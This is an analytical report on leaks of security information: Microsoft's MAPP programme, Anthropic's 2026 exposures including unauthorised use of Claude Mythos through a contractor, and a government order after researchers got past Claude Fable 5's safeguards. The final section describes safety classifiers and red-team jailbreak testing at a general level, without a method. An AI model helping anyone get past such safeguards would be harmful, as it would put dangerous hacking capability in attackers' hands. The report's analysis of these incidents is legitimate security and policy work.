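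Mandia told Congress that companies hesitate to share information because they fear lawsuits, falling share prices and bad publicity. He wanted confidential reporting and protection from liability, modeled on a system that lets American pilots report safety problems without punishment.

FireEye also had unusual advantages. It sold help to organisations that had been hacked, so responding competently to its own break-in advertised its services. It had no zero-days to lose and could keep using its tools. It could also give others a useful way to respond on the day it announced the theft. This last advantage matters most for the public, because the rules and the list of flaws would have helped people even if the disclosure had cost FireEye money.

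An AI developer would often lack these advantages. If somebody stole its model's weights, the developer would lose its main product, and it could not write a rule to detect every use of the copy, because the model's output might look like anyone else's text or code. Disclosure could still help potential victims prepare, but it would do less than FireEye's did. For a smaller loss, such as a stolen account or a leaked jailbreak, the developer might have a remedy, and it can warn software makers about flaws its model has found. When a test reaches somebody else's systems, as OpenAI's did in 2026, the developer can at least tell the victim what to look for.

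An intelligence agency that loses zero-days has more reason to stay silent in public than FireEye did, because an announcement could expose its operations and encourage others to look for the flaws. It also has no customers who might reward its honesty. But it can get a flaw patched without announcing anything, so the NSA's public silence about its own loss is easier to defend than its delay in warning Microsoft.

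## Microsoft's early-warning programme for software flaws

Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft shares details of software flaws with about 100 security companies shortly before it releases the patches, so that they can have defences ready for their customers. Each member signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). In 2012, Microsoft found that one member had broken this agreement. In 2025, it investigated whether another leak had helped Chinese hackers break into hundreds of organisations, but it has never said that it found one.

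### How the programme works

Van Horenbeeck (2012), who managed the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), wrote that Microsoft started it in 2008 because widely available tools let attackers quickly work out a flaw from its patch. Before then, security companies had to study the patches too, racing the attackers, and their customers got protection hours or days after a patch came out.

MAPP members get a technical description of each flaw and instructions for recognising an attack. They may also get a proof of concept, which is code or a file that triggers the flaw but is not meant to do further harm, to test whether their products would block it. They are not allowed to release their protections before the patch. The programme mainly benefits organisations that test patches before installing them, as many hospitals do. It can't help against a flaw that Microsoft doesn't know about.

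Microsoft now has four tiers:

| Tier | Notice before the patch | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Those that must report flaws to others by law or policy; they get general information and no proof of concept |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Others, including most new members |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | Experienced members that share data about attacks |
| Validate | Not published | Invited members that test Microsoft's instructions |

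Microsoft gave members 24 hours' notice until 2013, when it extended the period to three business days, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Extends MAPP To Incident Responders* (2013). The extension came only a year after the first known leak, so Microsoft evidently still thought early sharing was worth the risk. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) reports that by 2025 some members were getting up to two weeks' notice.

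### The 2012 leak

In May 2011, the researcher Luigi Auriemma found a flaw in Remote Desktop, a Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. He reported it through the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to software makers. Microsoft learned of it in August and released a patch on 13 March 2012, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2012). By 15 March, anyone could download code that used the flaw to crash unpatched computers.

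Auriemma recognised his own work in the code. It also contained "MSRC11678", a case number from Microsoft's security team, according to Computerwoche's *Microsoft blames security info-sharing program for attack code leak*. The Zero Day Initiative denied being the source. Microsoft's *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (Wee, 2012) said the code appeared to match what the company had given MAPP members. In May, Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese security company, had breached its non-disclosure agreement and had been removed from the programme.

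The case number pointed to Microsoft as the file's source, but if every member had received the same file, the number couldn't show which member leaked it. Microsoft would not explain how it had traced the leak or what exactly DPTech had done, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak*. The public therefore has only Microsoft's word that DPTech was responsible for the leak, although Microsoft had little reason to invent a breach that embarrassed its own programme. DPTech's motive is also unknown.

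The leak probably did limited harm. The code could crash a computer but not take it over, and a patch was already available. Skilled attackers could also have written similar code by studying the patch, so the leak may have saved them only a few days' work.

### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for storing and sharing an organisation's documents. In May 2025 a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated a flaw in it at a hacking competition in Berlin. Microsoft scheduled a patch for 8 July, but attacks began the day before. Microsoft blamed two groups that it linked to the Chinese state and a third group, which it thought was based in China and which used the flaw to spread ransomware. The attackers broke into more than 400 companies and government agencies, including the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early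 Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

Experts suspected a leak from MAPP because the attacks began just before the patch and several groups used the flaw at about the same time. Microsoft had told members about the SharePoint problems on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to TipRanks' *Microsoft (MSFT) Limits China Access After SharePoint Hack*. These dates probably correspond to different tiers, since they fall 14 days, 5 days and 1 day before the patch. If the Chinese members heard only on 7 July, someone would have had to pass on the details and start an attack within hours. That is possible, especially with a proof of concept, but a leak is much more plausible if some of them heard earlier. Microsoft has not said which members heard when.

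The attackers could instead have found the flaw themselves, or learned about it from somebody outside MAPP. Babu reported in *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert* that Microsoft's July patch did not completely fix the flaw. Attackers could have studied the patch and found a way around it, which could explain the later attacks but not those on 7 July. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025), published on 25 July, more than two weeks after the patch, described widespread attacks over the previous several days.

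Nobody has publicly proved that MAPP leaked in 2025. Microsoft's spokesperson, David Cuddy, declined to share the findings of the company's inquiry and said there were "multiple working theories on the cause". Microsoft had also suspected at least two Chinese members in 2021, after a large hacking campaign against its Exchange email servers, but it didn't publicly name them. The 2012 leak is the only one Microsoft is known to have confirmed.

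In July 2025 Microsoft stopped giving proof-of-concept code to members in countries where companies must report flaws to the government. Cuddy said that these members would get a more general description when the patch came out. Microsoft's current rules instead allow them six hours' notice, but Chinese members used to get at least 24. FDD (2025), a Washington research organisation, wrote that the restrictions appeared to confirm that China was passing MAPP information to its hackers. That goes too far, because Microsoft could have restricted access as a precaution without knowing whether anyone had leaked information.

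### The Chinese reporting rule

According to The Wire China, three Chinese government bodies issued a rule in 2021 requiring companies in the industry to report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. Claims Journal says the rule also covers individual researchers. Dakota Cary, a consultant who studies Chinese hacking, found that the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service, can see whatever companies report. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) says the intelligence service uses flaws submitted to the government for spying.

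Whether a Chinese member can obey both the 48-hour reporting rule and its NDA depends partly on how much notice it gets. With 24 hours' notice, the deadline falls a day after the patch, when the flaw is no longer secret. With five days' notice, the deadline falls three days before the patch, so the member would have to break either the rule or the NDA. These accounts of the rule also leave some doubt about whether a company has "discovered" a flaw that Microsoft told it about. But a company that wants to please officials can report at once instead of waiting for the deadline.

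Some MAPP members had another reason to report flaws to the Chinese government. The Wire China counted 19 Chinese companies in the programme in 2025, and 12 of them also supported a flaw database run by the Ministry of State Security. Ten of those 12 were in the database's top category, which requires a company to submit at least 20 flaws a year, including three critical ones. A company could meet this quota honestly with flaws it had found itself, so the arrangement is evidence that members had an incentive to leak, but not that any of them did.

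Contracts are a weak protection against a government's demands. Many NDAs allow disclosures that the law requires, so a member that reports a flaw to its government may not be in breach. Without this exception, a company would have to defy its own government to honour an agreement with a foreign supplier, which few companies would do. Microsoft's present approach makes more sense, as the company requires applicants to disclose any duty to report flaws and gives less information to those that have one.

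Expelling all the Chinese members would have delayed protection for those companies' customers. Microsoft still lists several as partners, including Alibaba and Baidu. Adam Kozy, another consultant on Chinese hacking, told The Wire China that keeping them in the programme also lets the United States see more of what China can do.

### What a contract can do about a leak

To win a case for breach of confidence under an NDA, Microsoft would generally have to show that the information was confidential, that a member had agreed to protect it, and that the member had disclosed or misused it. Disclosure is hard to prove because other people can find the same flaw independently. Once the patch is out, the member can also argue that somebody worked out the details from it.

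Marked copies make a leak easier to trace. The sender gives each recipient a slightly different version of the file, perhaps by adding a unique harmless string of characters, and records who got which. If a file appears in public, the marker shows whose copy it was. The sender still has to prove that the recipient leaked it, since a hacker could have stolen it from the recipient's network. Marking fails if the leaker describes the flaw in their own words instead of passing on the file, or if two recipients compare their copies and remove the differences.

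An audit clause lets the sender inspect a member's records, for example to see who opened a file. Depending on the contract, the sender may first need to show a reasonable suspicion, or may not need to show anything. Microsoft's public rules don't mention audits, but they require members to report on their use of the information 10 and 30 days after each release. These reports can show that a member used the information to protect customers, but not that it didn't also give the information to somebody else.

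Tiered access is easier to use because the sender doesn't have to prove wrongdoing. Suspension and expulsion can be nearly as easy if the contract gives the sender enough discretion, and Microsoft reserves the right to decide membership at its discretion. Suspension suits cases where the evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Expulsion also stops a company from advertising its membership to customers. Lost business can be a stronger deterrent than a lawsuit, as it was for Mercor, a supplier to AI developers, in 2026. But expulsion prevents only future leaks, and it delays protection for the expelled company's customers.

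Damages require the most proof. Microsoft would have to show that the member breached the contract, that the breach caused a loss, and how large the loss was. Even if it could prove that a member leaked the SharePoint flaw, it would have to separate the break-ins caused by the leak from those caused by its own incomplete patch. A contract can fix the sum in advance to avoid a dispute over the amount, but courts may refuse to enforce a sum far out of proportion to the likely loss. If Microsoft won, it might still have to collect the money in a foreign country.

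Even a full payment would go mostly to Microsoft, though the hacked organisations bear much of the loss and usually can't sue under a contract between Microsoft and a security company. Payment also can't take back documents that a spy agency has copied. A court order forbidding disclosure would be more useful, but only if Microsoft learned of the leak before it happened.

### How many companies to tell

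A security company with millions of customers can protect many people at once, so telling more companies can do a lot of good. But each additional member is another possible source of a leak. If each of *n* members has the same independent chance *p* of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for an invented group of 10 members, the 47 members MAPP had in July 2009 according to Microsoft (2009), and the roughly 100 it had in 2025.

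| Members | If each has a 0.1% chance | If each has a 0.3% chance | If each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 47 | 5% | 13% | 38% |
| 100 | 10% | 26% | 63% |

MAPP's history gives a rough idea of which column is realistic. If membership grew steadily from 2009 to 2025, the programme has had about 1,200 member-years (one company's membership for one year). One confirmed leak in that time is a rate of about 0.1% per member per year. Adding the two suspected members from 2021 and one for 2025 would raise it to about 0.3%. The true rate could be higher, because a careful leaker might never attract suspicion.

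The benefit of sharing is even harder to measure. Microsoft (2010) cited a claim by Sourcefire, a MAPP member, that the programme had reduced the risk of attack by more than 75% in some cases. Sourcefire sold security products and had an interest in saying so, and "some cases" could mean very few. Still, the programme helps every month, and known leaks are rare. If the chance of a leak is 10% a year, the average leak would have to do about ten times as much harm as MAPP prevents in a year to outweigh the programme's benefit. At 26%, it would have to do about four times as much.

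The programme's risks and benefits depend on who its members are as well as how many it has. In 2009 the smallest members protected tens of thousands of customers and the largest hundreds of millions. If a small company and a large one are equally likely to leak, admitting either adds the same risk, but the large one can protect thousands of times as many customers. Careful selection can also reduce risk without shrinking the programme. With 100 members, halving each one's chance of leaking from 1% to 0.5% reduces the total risk about as much as expelling half of them would. Anthropic faced a similar choice when it decided which organisations could use Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing.

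The formula's weakest assumption is that members leak independently. One government can pressure all the companies in its territory, and if several of them report the same flaw to it, the first report causes nearly all the damage. Expelling half of the Chinese members would then barely reduce the risk, because the government could get the same information from the rest. Microsoft therefore has a good reason to restrict what every member under such a law receives, even without evidence against any particular company.

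## The exposure of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it considered too dangerous for general release. This gave them a head start on attackers, as Microsoft's early-warning programme does, but Anthropic shared a tool for finding flaws rather than the details of particular flaws. A small unauthorised group was using the model from the day Anthropic announced it. By then Anthropic had also exposed a draft announcement of Mythos and the source code of another product.

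| Became public | What got out | Who brought it to light | Whether Anthropic could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2026 | Nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including the draft | Fortune | It could close the store, but readers already knew about the model |
| 31 March | About 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code | Chaofan Shou, in public | No, because copies spread within hours |
| 21 April | Use of Mythos Preview | Bloomberg | It could end the access, but not take back anything the users had saved |

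None of the three is known to have included model weights, so nobody could copy Mythos and run it independently, as people did with LLaMA.

### The draft announcement

Anthropic kept website material in a store where files were public unless someone marked them private, and its staff had not marked all of them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that close to 3,000 files in the store had never appeared on the company's news or research pages. Most seemed to be leftover images, banners and logos, but one image's title mentioned an employee's parental leave, and a document gave details of a private retreat in England for the heads of large European companies.

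The draft described Claude Mythos as the most powerful model Anthropic had developed. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the draft's claim that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The draft also warned that more such models were coming and would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic therefore planned to let defenders use Mythos first.

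An attacker could have gained very little from the draft. It contained no exploit or method, and Anthropic announced the model publicly 12 days later. Knowing about Mythos early might have helped someone who wanted to steal or access it. The retreat document was probably more useful than the draft to anyone planning to deceive or follow business leaders.

Anthropic learned of the exposure from Fortune on 26 March and closed the store to the public that day. It blamed "human error" in setting up an outside supplier's software and said the files did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. The company, which promotes its use of AI to automate much of its software development, also said its own AI tools had not caused the mistake. It confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers.

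In its statements to Fortune, Anthropic did not say how long the files had been public or who else had downloaded them. Anyone with some technical knowledge could have searched the store without logging in. Nolan points out that AI coding tools, including Anthropic's, make this kind of search much easier, so companies can no longer count on such a mistake going unnoticed.

### The source code of Claude Code

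Claude Code is a tool that lets Anthropic's models write and change software for a programmer. On 31 March the company released a routine update containing a file that led to the tool's full source code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Chaofan Shou quickly found it, and within hours people had copied the code to GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and were analysing it.

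The code was for the harness, the software around an AI model that tells it how to use other programs and sets some limits on what it does. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, thought this leak could hurt Anthropic more than the leak of the draft, because competitors could learn from the harness to improve their own products. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, worried that details of Anthropic's internal systems could also help skilled attackers get around its safeguards. That is possible, but customers already had the finished version of the tool on their computers. The leak made the software much easier to read, which helps an attacker less than getting something entirely new.

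Anthropic probably learned of this exposure from the public discussion. The company said that human error in packaging the release had caused it, that it involved no sensitive customer data or credentials, and that it was "not a security breach". Nobody broke in, but readers could learn as much from the code as if someone had.

Paz thought somebody had taken a shortcut around the normal release checks, but Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed them. If the company is right, its normal checks failed to stop the release of half a million lines of private code, which is about as worrying as a bypass. An early version of Claude Code had also exposed its source code in February 2025. After the 2026 release, Anthropic promised new measures to prevent another leak. It also sent takedown requests, but CPO Magazine's *Taking Stock of the Anthropic Source Code Leak* reported that the code had already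 spread too widely for them to work.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, together with Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected organisations access to it. Participants search software for flaws with the model, then check its findings and fix the real flaws. The aim is to fix as many as possible before attackers get a model that can find them too.

The 11 outside launch partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Around 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered $100 million in credits for its models and gave $4 million to organisations that work on the security of open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. Much of the world's software depends on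 such code, and the volunteers who often maintain it could not otherwise afford many searches with an expensive model.

Some early evidence suggested that the programme's approach worked. Mozilla said on 21 April that it had used a preview of Mythos to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). It is harder to tell how many of these needed Mythos, because Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* notes that some older models can find many of the same flaws, though more slowly and perhaps less well. That makes Mythos's contribution smaller, but it also means that attackers with older models could have found some of the flaws, so fixing them was urgent anyway.

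Glasswing's risks differ from those of Microsoft's programme because somebody who misuses Mythos may find flaws that no software maker knows about, while a leaked warning from Microsoft concerns flaws that the company is about to patch. However, Anthropic can watch how people use its model and shut them out if it notices that something is wrong, whereas Microsoft cannot take back a file it has sent.

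The participants' own findings are also dangerous, because a participant with a long list of zero-days has something like the NSA's stockpile until the software's makers patch them. Finding flaws faster therefore helps only if the makers can also patch them faster.

### The unauthorised use of Mythos

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since 7 April. They belonged to a Discord group that collects information about unreleased AI models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they got in through a supplier's environment, using information from a breach at another company, Mercor, and the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models.

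The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it had access but much weaker evidence of what it had done during the previous two weeks. Bloomberg's source said that the group had not used Mythos for hacking. According to Tom's Hardware, it had asked only for simple things, such as making websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. This is plausible for people whose hobby is trying new models, but the account comes from the group's side, and its members had good reason to describe their use as harmless.

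A malicious user could have gained much more. Anthropic says that in tests Mythos found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working exploits. Someone with access for two weeks could have saved exploits and kept using them after losing the account, at least until the software makers patched the flaws. The number of exploits is hard to estimate because it would depend on how much use the supplier's account allowed and how well the person could check the results.

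How much Mythos would have helped attackers also depends on what they could do with other models. A group linked to the Chinese state had already used Claude Code, which anyone can buy, to try to break into about 30 organisations before Anthropic detected the campaign. Mythos would have mattered most to attackers who needed new flaws in well-defended software, because older models were worse at finding them.

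Anthropic seems to have learned of the access from Bloomberg, since it said it was investigating "a report claiming" that it had happened. It confirmed the investigation to CBS News on 22 April. Anthropic had found no sign that the activity had gone beyond the supplier's environment or affected its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. This is some reassurance about Anthropic's other data but little about Mythos, because the group could use the model without leaving the supplier's environment.

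Anthropic is not known to have published the outcome of its investigation, so it remains unclear how many people used the model, what they asked it to do, when their access ended and whether they could also reach other unreleased models, as Tom's Hardware suggests. If the supplier's system recorded the requests, Anthropic could check the group's account against those records, which outsiders cannot do. A short public statement of what the records showed would have settled much of the argument about harm.

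### Whether restricted release still makes sense

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen". He reasoned that thousands of people at the participating companies probably had access, and each additional person made a leak more likely. The risk can be substantial even if nearly everyone is trustworthy. If 5,000 people each independently have a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing on their access in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%.

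The exposure reportedly came through a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, not through one of the Glasswing participants, the companies using Mythos to secure their software. A list of those participants therefore omits some of the people who might leak. Developers hire outside evaluators partly to make their models safer by finding problems the developers have missed. This case suggests that the evaluators' own security needs as much attention as the participants' does, and perhaps more, because evaluators may get a model before anyone else.

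Lindner also concluded, too confidently, that if a Discord group could get Mythos, China must already have it. The group had a member with a contractor's credentials, and Lindner offered no evidence that Chinese spies had anything similar. Still, intelligence services routinely recruit insiders and would try harder than hobbyists to hide. An organisation with valuable secrets should probably plan for the possibility that a hostile state has used Mythos or soon will.

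The exposure does not make general release a better choice. A restricted release is useful if it keeps a model from most attackers long enough for defenders to fix many of the flaws it can find. A few people using the model to make websites barely shorten that time, and ordinary criminals, who do much of the damage after a public leak, still lack access. The Next Web similarly wrote that the access weakened the case for Glasswing but did not destroy it. The case would be considerably weaker if the group had shared its access widely or sold it.

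The choice of recipients also drew criticism. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) pointed out that the group had the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA advises the operators of power grids, hospitals and other essential services, so leaving it out of the first round seems hard to justify on security grounds alone.

In June, Anthropic admitted another 150 organisations to the programme, bringing the total to about 200, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The new members were in 15 countries and included power, healthcare and communications companies. By the same calculation as for Microsoft's programme, if each organisation has a 0.1% chance of leaking access in a year, going from 50 to 200 organisations raises the chance of at least one leak from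 about 5% to 18%.

The 0.1% figure is invented, and the calculation leaves out suppliers. The expansion may still have been right, because a hospital or power company that can't use Mythos may remain exposed to flaws that attackers will soon be able to find. But it means the programme needs to work even if someone leaks, with monitoring that quickly detects an unfamiliar user. That month, the US government imposed export controls on another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, after a separate finding about its safeguards.

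### Investors and officials

Fortune reported on the draft after US markets closed on 26 March, and shares in security companies fell the next day. Investors may have feared that attackers would overwhelm the companies' products, or that customers would use AI instead of buying them. The fall could also have had causes unrelated to Mythos, and one day's fall in one group of shares isn't enough to distinguish the leak's effect from that of other news about technology companies.

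Later events fit poorly with the more pessimistic readings. Two listed security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were among the Glasswing launch partners, so Anthropic evidently expected to work with the industry as well as compete with it. After the theft of FireEye's tools, investors marked down FireEye's own shares. Anthropic had no listed shares when Mythos was exposed, and the visible losses fell on shareholders of other companies.

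Federal officials and leaders at the International Monetary Fund had raised concerns about Mythos falling into the wrong hands, according to CBS News. Some experts worried especially about banks, hospitals and government systems. These concerns were mostly about what the model could do and were not a reaction to the Discord group. Banks are an obvious target because they hold money and depend on one another, so a break-in at one can disrupt others. JPMorganChase was both a likely target and one of the few banks able to use Mythos to look for flaws in its own systems.

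The access also came at a bad time for Anthropic, which was suing the Defense Department for blacklisting it as a supply-chain risk. The day before Bloomberg's report, President Trump had said a deal between the two was possible. The Next Web argued that the incident would help officials who thought Anthropic could not control its own technology, and would complicate the company's case, which relied partly on its claim to apply strict access controls. That seems a fair prediction of the arguments each side would make, but there is no public evidence that the incident changed the outcome.

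### The criticism of Anthropic's security

The exposures embarrassed Anthropic, which presents itself as taking the dangers of AI more seriously than its competitors do. Aaron Turner, a security specialist at the advisory firm IANS, asked whether it was possible for Anthropic "to get anything right when it comes to security". His complaints in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) included the lost source code, the unauthorized access to Mythos, and earlier products released without controls he considered basic.

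His colleague Jake Williams argued that if Mythos were as dangerous as Anthropic implied, failing to build excellent systems for detecting unusual use would be wildly irresponsible. He suspected that Anthropic was restricting Mythos mainly because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing".

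Williams may be partly right about capacity, since the leaked draft called the model expensive to run and not ready for general release. But the failure to detect the group is weak evidence about how dangerous the model is. Systems that look for harmful requests would have had nothing to find if the group was only making websites through a contractor's account. Catching the group would have required checking who was using the account. Anthropic could have sincerely believed the model was dangerous and still neglected that check, just as the NSA could lose its tools without thinking they were harmless.

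Anthropic's replies to the three exposures were narrow. It attributed the draft and the source code to human error, and stressed that the Mythos access had come through a supplier. These explanations are probably accurate, and such errors are common. Nolan notes that Apple exposed the names of unreleased iPhones on its website in 2018 and the code of its online App Store in 2025. But Anthropic, unlike Apple, was asking the public to trust it with a model that it considered too dangerous to sell. Every large company will have some careless employees and suppliers, so the security system for such a model has to withstand their mistakes.

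Later events give a mixed picture of whether Anthropic improved. In October 2026, outside researchers used AI agents to get into its business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, 2026). A brief news summary, AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), reports that they reached some sales, personnel and IT data but no source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also reports Anthropic's statement that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before the researchers told the company. If so, its detection worked better than in April, although access again came through a supplier's product.

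The exposures do not seem to have done lasting commercial damage. Anthropic filed to go public that October, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that investors were expected to value it at more than $1 trillion. In the filing, Anthropic warns that outsiders or employees could get unauthorised access to its proprietary data, and that a spy might apply for a job under a false name. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings aren't an admission that any of this had happened.

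### Mercor

Mercor, a San Francisco company, recruits specialists to train and test AI models for clients that have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In March 2026 hackers broke into its systems through LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting software to AI models, which another group had compromised. They allegedly stole about four terabytes of data, and some of it later helped the Discord group find Mythos.

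The information about Anthropic would not have given anyone access to Mythos by itself. It became useful when the group combined it with a contractor's credentials. A supplier can easily undervalue such information, because it may see no reason to guard a fact about how a customer organises its systems as closely as a password.

Tom's Hardware traces the chain one company further back, to Delve, which had provided LiteLLM with allegedly fake security credentials. Blaming Delve for the breach probably goes too far, because a worthless certificate does not let a hacker in. But it can persuade a customer not to look more closely, and each company in such a chain relies on checks that another claims to have made.

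Meta paused its contracts with Mercor. This is understandable, since such a contractor can learn what a developer is training its models to do and how it judges their answers. The pause may have become permanent. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, wrote in July that Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach. Like an expulsion from Microsoft's programme, this penalty required no proof in court.

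Several Mercor workers filed class actions on 1 April. HR Dive, an employment news site, counted at least four that month in the federal court for Northern California. The Wall Street Journal soon counted at least seven, in an article reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*. The exposed material allegedly included recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. The harm from exposed facial data could last, because people can't change their faces as they would a stolen password.

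The workers accuse Mercor of negligence, invasion of privacy and breach of an implied contract, among other things, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*. An implied contract is one that a court infers from the parties' conduct. The workers would argue that by requiring their personal data, Mercor also promised to protect it, even without a written agreement. Mercor can reply that it was one of reportedly thousands of companies affected by the problem with LiteLLM. That would help more against a claim that it should have discovered the problem first than against a claim that it kept too much sensitive data or stored it carelessly.

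Bloomberg Law's *AI talent recruiter Mercor hit with suit over March data breach* reported another suit, which names Delve and LiteLLM as well as Mercor. The suit relies partly on an Illinois law that requires employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to analyse their video interviews. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* describes the stolen data as potentially including highly sensitive personal and professional information. The law firm represents the plaintiffs in a suit filed on 21 April, so it has an interest in stressing the harm.

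No ruling on the main claims and no settlement was publicly known by November 2026. The suits may take years, and the plaintiffs will probably have to show that the exposure harmed them, which is hard without knowing what the thieves did with the data. The suits concern the workers' personal data, not the information about Anthropic. As with a leak from Microsoft's programme, anyone attacked with the help of Mythos would have had no contract to sue under.

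On 10 November, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation in October 2025, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Losing Meta may still have hurt, since the valuation could have been higher without the breach. But investors were evidently willing to overlook one lost customer and at least seven lawsuits while AI developers were spending so heavily on training.

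## The safeguard finding that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Three days after Anthropic released its AI model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using it. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it shut the model down for everyone, and Fable 5 stayed offline for almost three weeks.

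Nobody had stolen anything, and there is no sign that the method Amazon found became public. The two sides disagreed about how much the method added to what attackers could already do, and they had no agreed way to measure it. In November an industry group published a draft scale for measuring this.

### From the release to the order

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The public version's safety therefore depended heavily on its safeguards.

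Classifiers were an important part of the safeguards. These smaller AI systems watch a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours before the launch looking for ways past the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful help.

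Anthropic expected people to find narrower jailbreaks. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, notes that the British institute developed one for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. So anyone who had followed the testing should not have been surprised that somebody could get past the safeguards.

| Date (2026) | Event |
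|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon raises its concerns with senior officials, according to Politico |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm in Washington | Anthropic receives the order and then shuts down both models |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

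Accounts of the last day before the order conflict, and Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* summarizes both. Officials told The Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A person familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly got 90 minutes to withdraw it and had heard nothing before then about a national security threat. Both accounts could be partly true if officials raised the problem on Thursday and set the deadline on Friday. The sources were anonymous, and each had reason to favor their own side's account.

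### The legal basis

US export law can treat an American company's sharing of controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The June order followed a similar principle. It required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own employees. US rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens for this purpose, but Anthropic's summary of the order mentions no such exception.

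Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular advanced AI model for national security reasons. Neither the law firm nor Anthropic identified the regulation behind the order. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did for Nvidia's most advanced chips in 2022, and it may have done something similar here.

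It is less clear whether this power extends to a model running on the developer's own computers. The department has advised that letting a customer use software on a remote server is generally not an export of the software, because the customer never gets a copy. Fable 5's users likewise received its answers but not its weights. The government could argue that some of those answers would contain knowledge it is entitled to control. No court is known to have ruled on this before Commerce lifted the order, so the question remains open. The Dutch appeal ruling similarly left open whether Ron Fouchier had needed an export licence for his bird flu paper.

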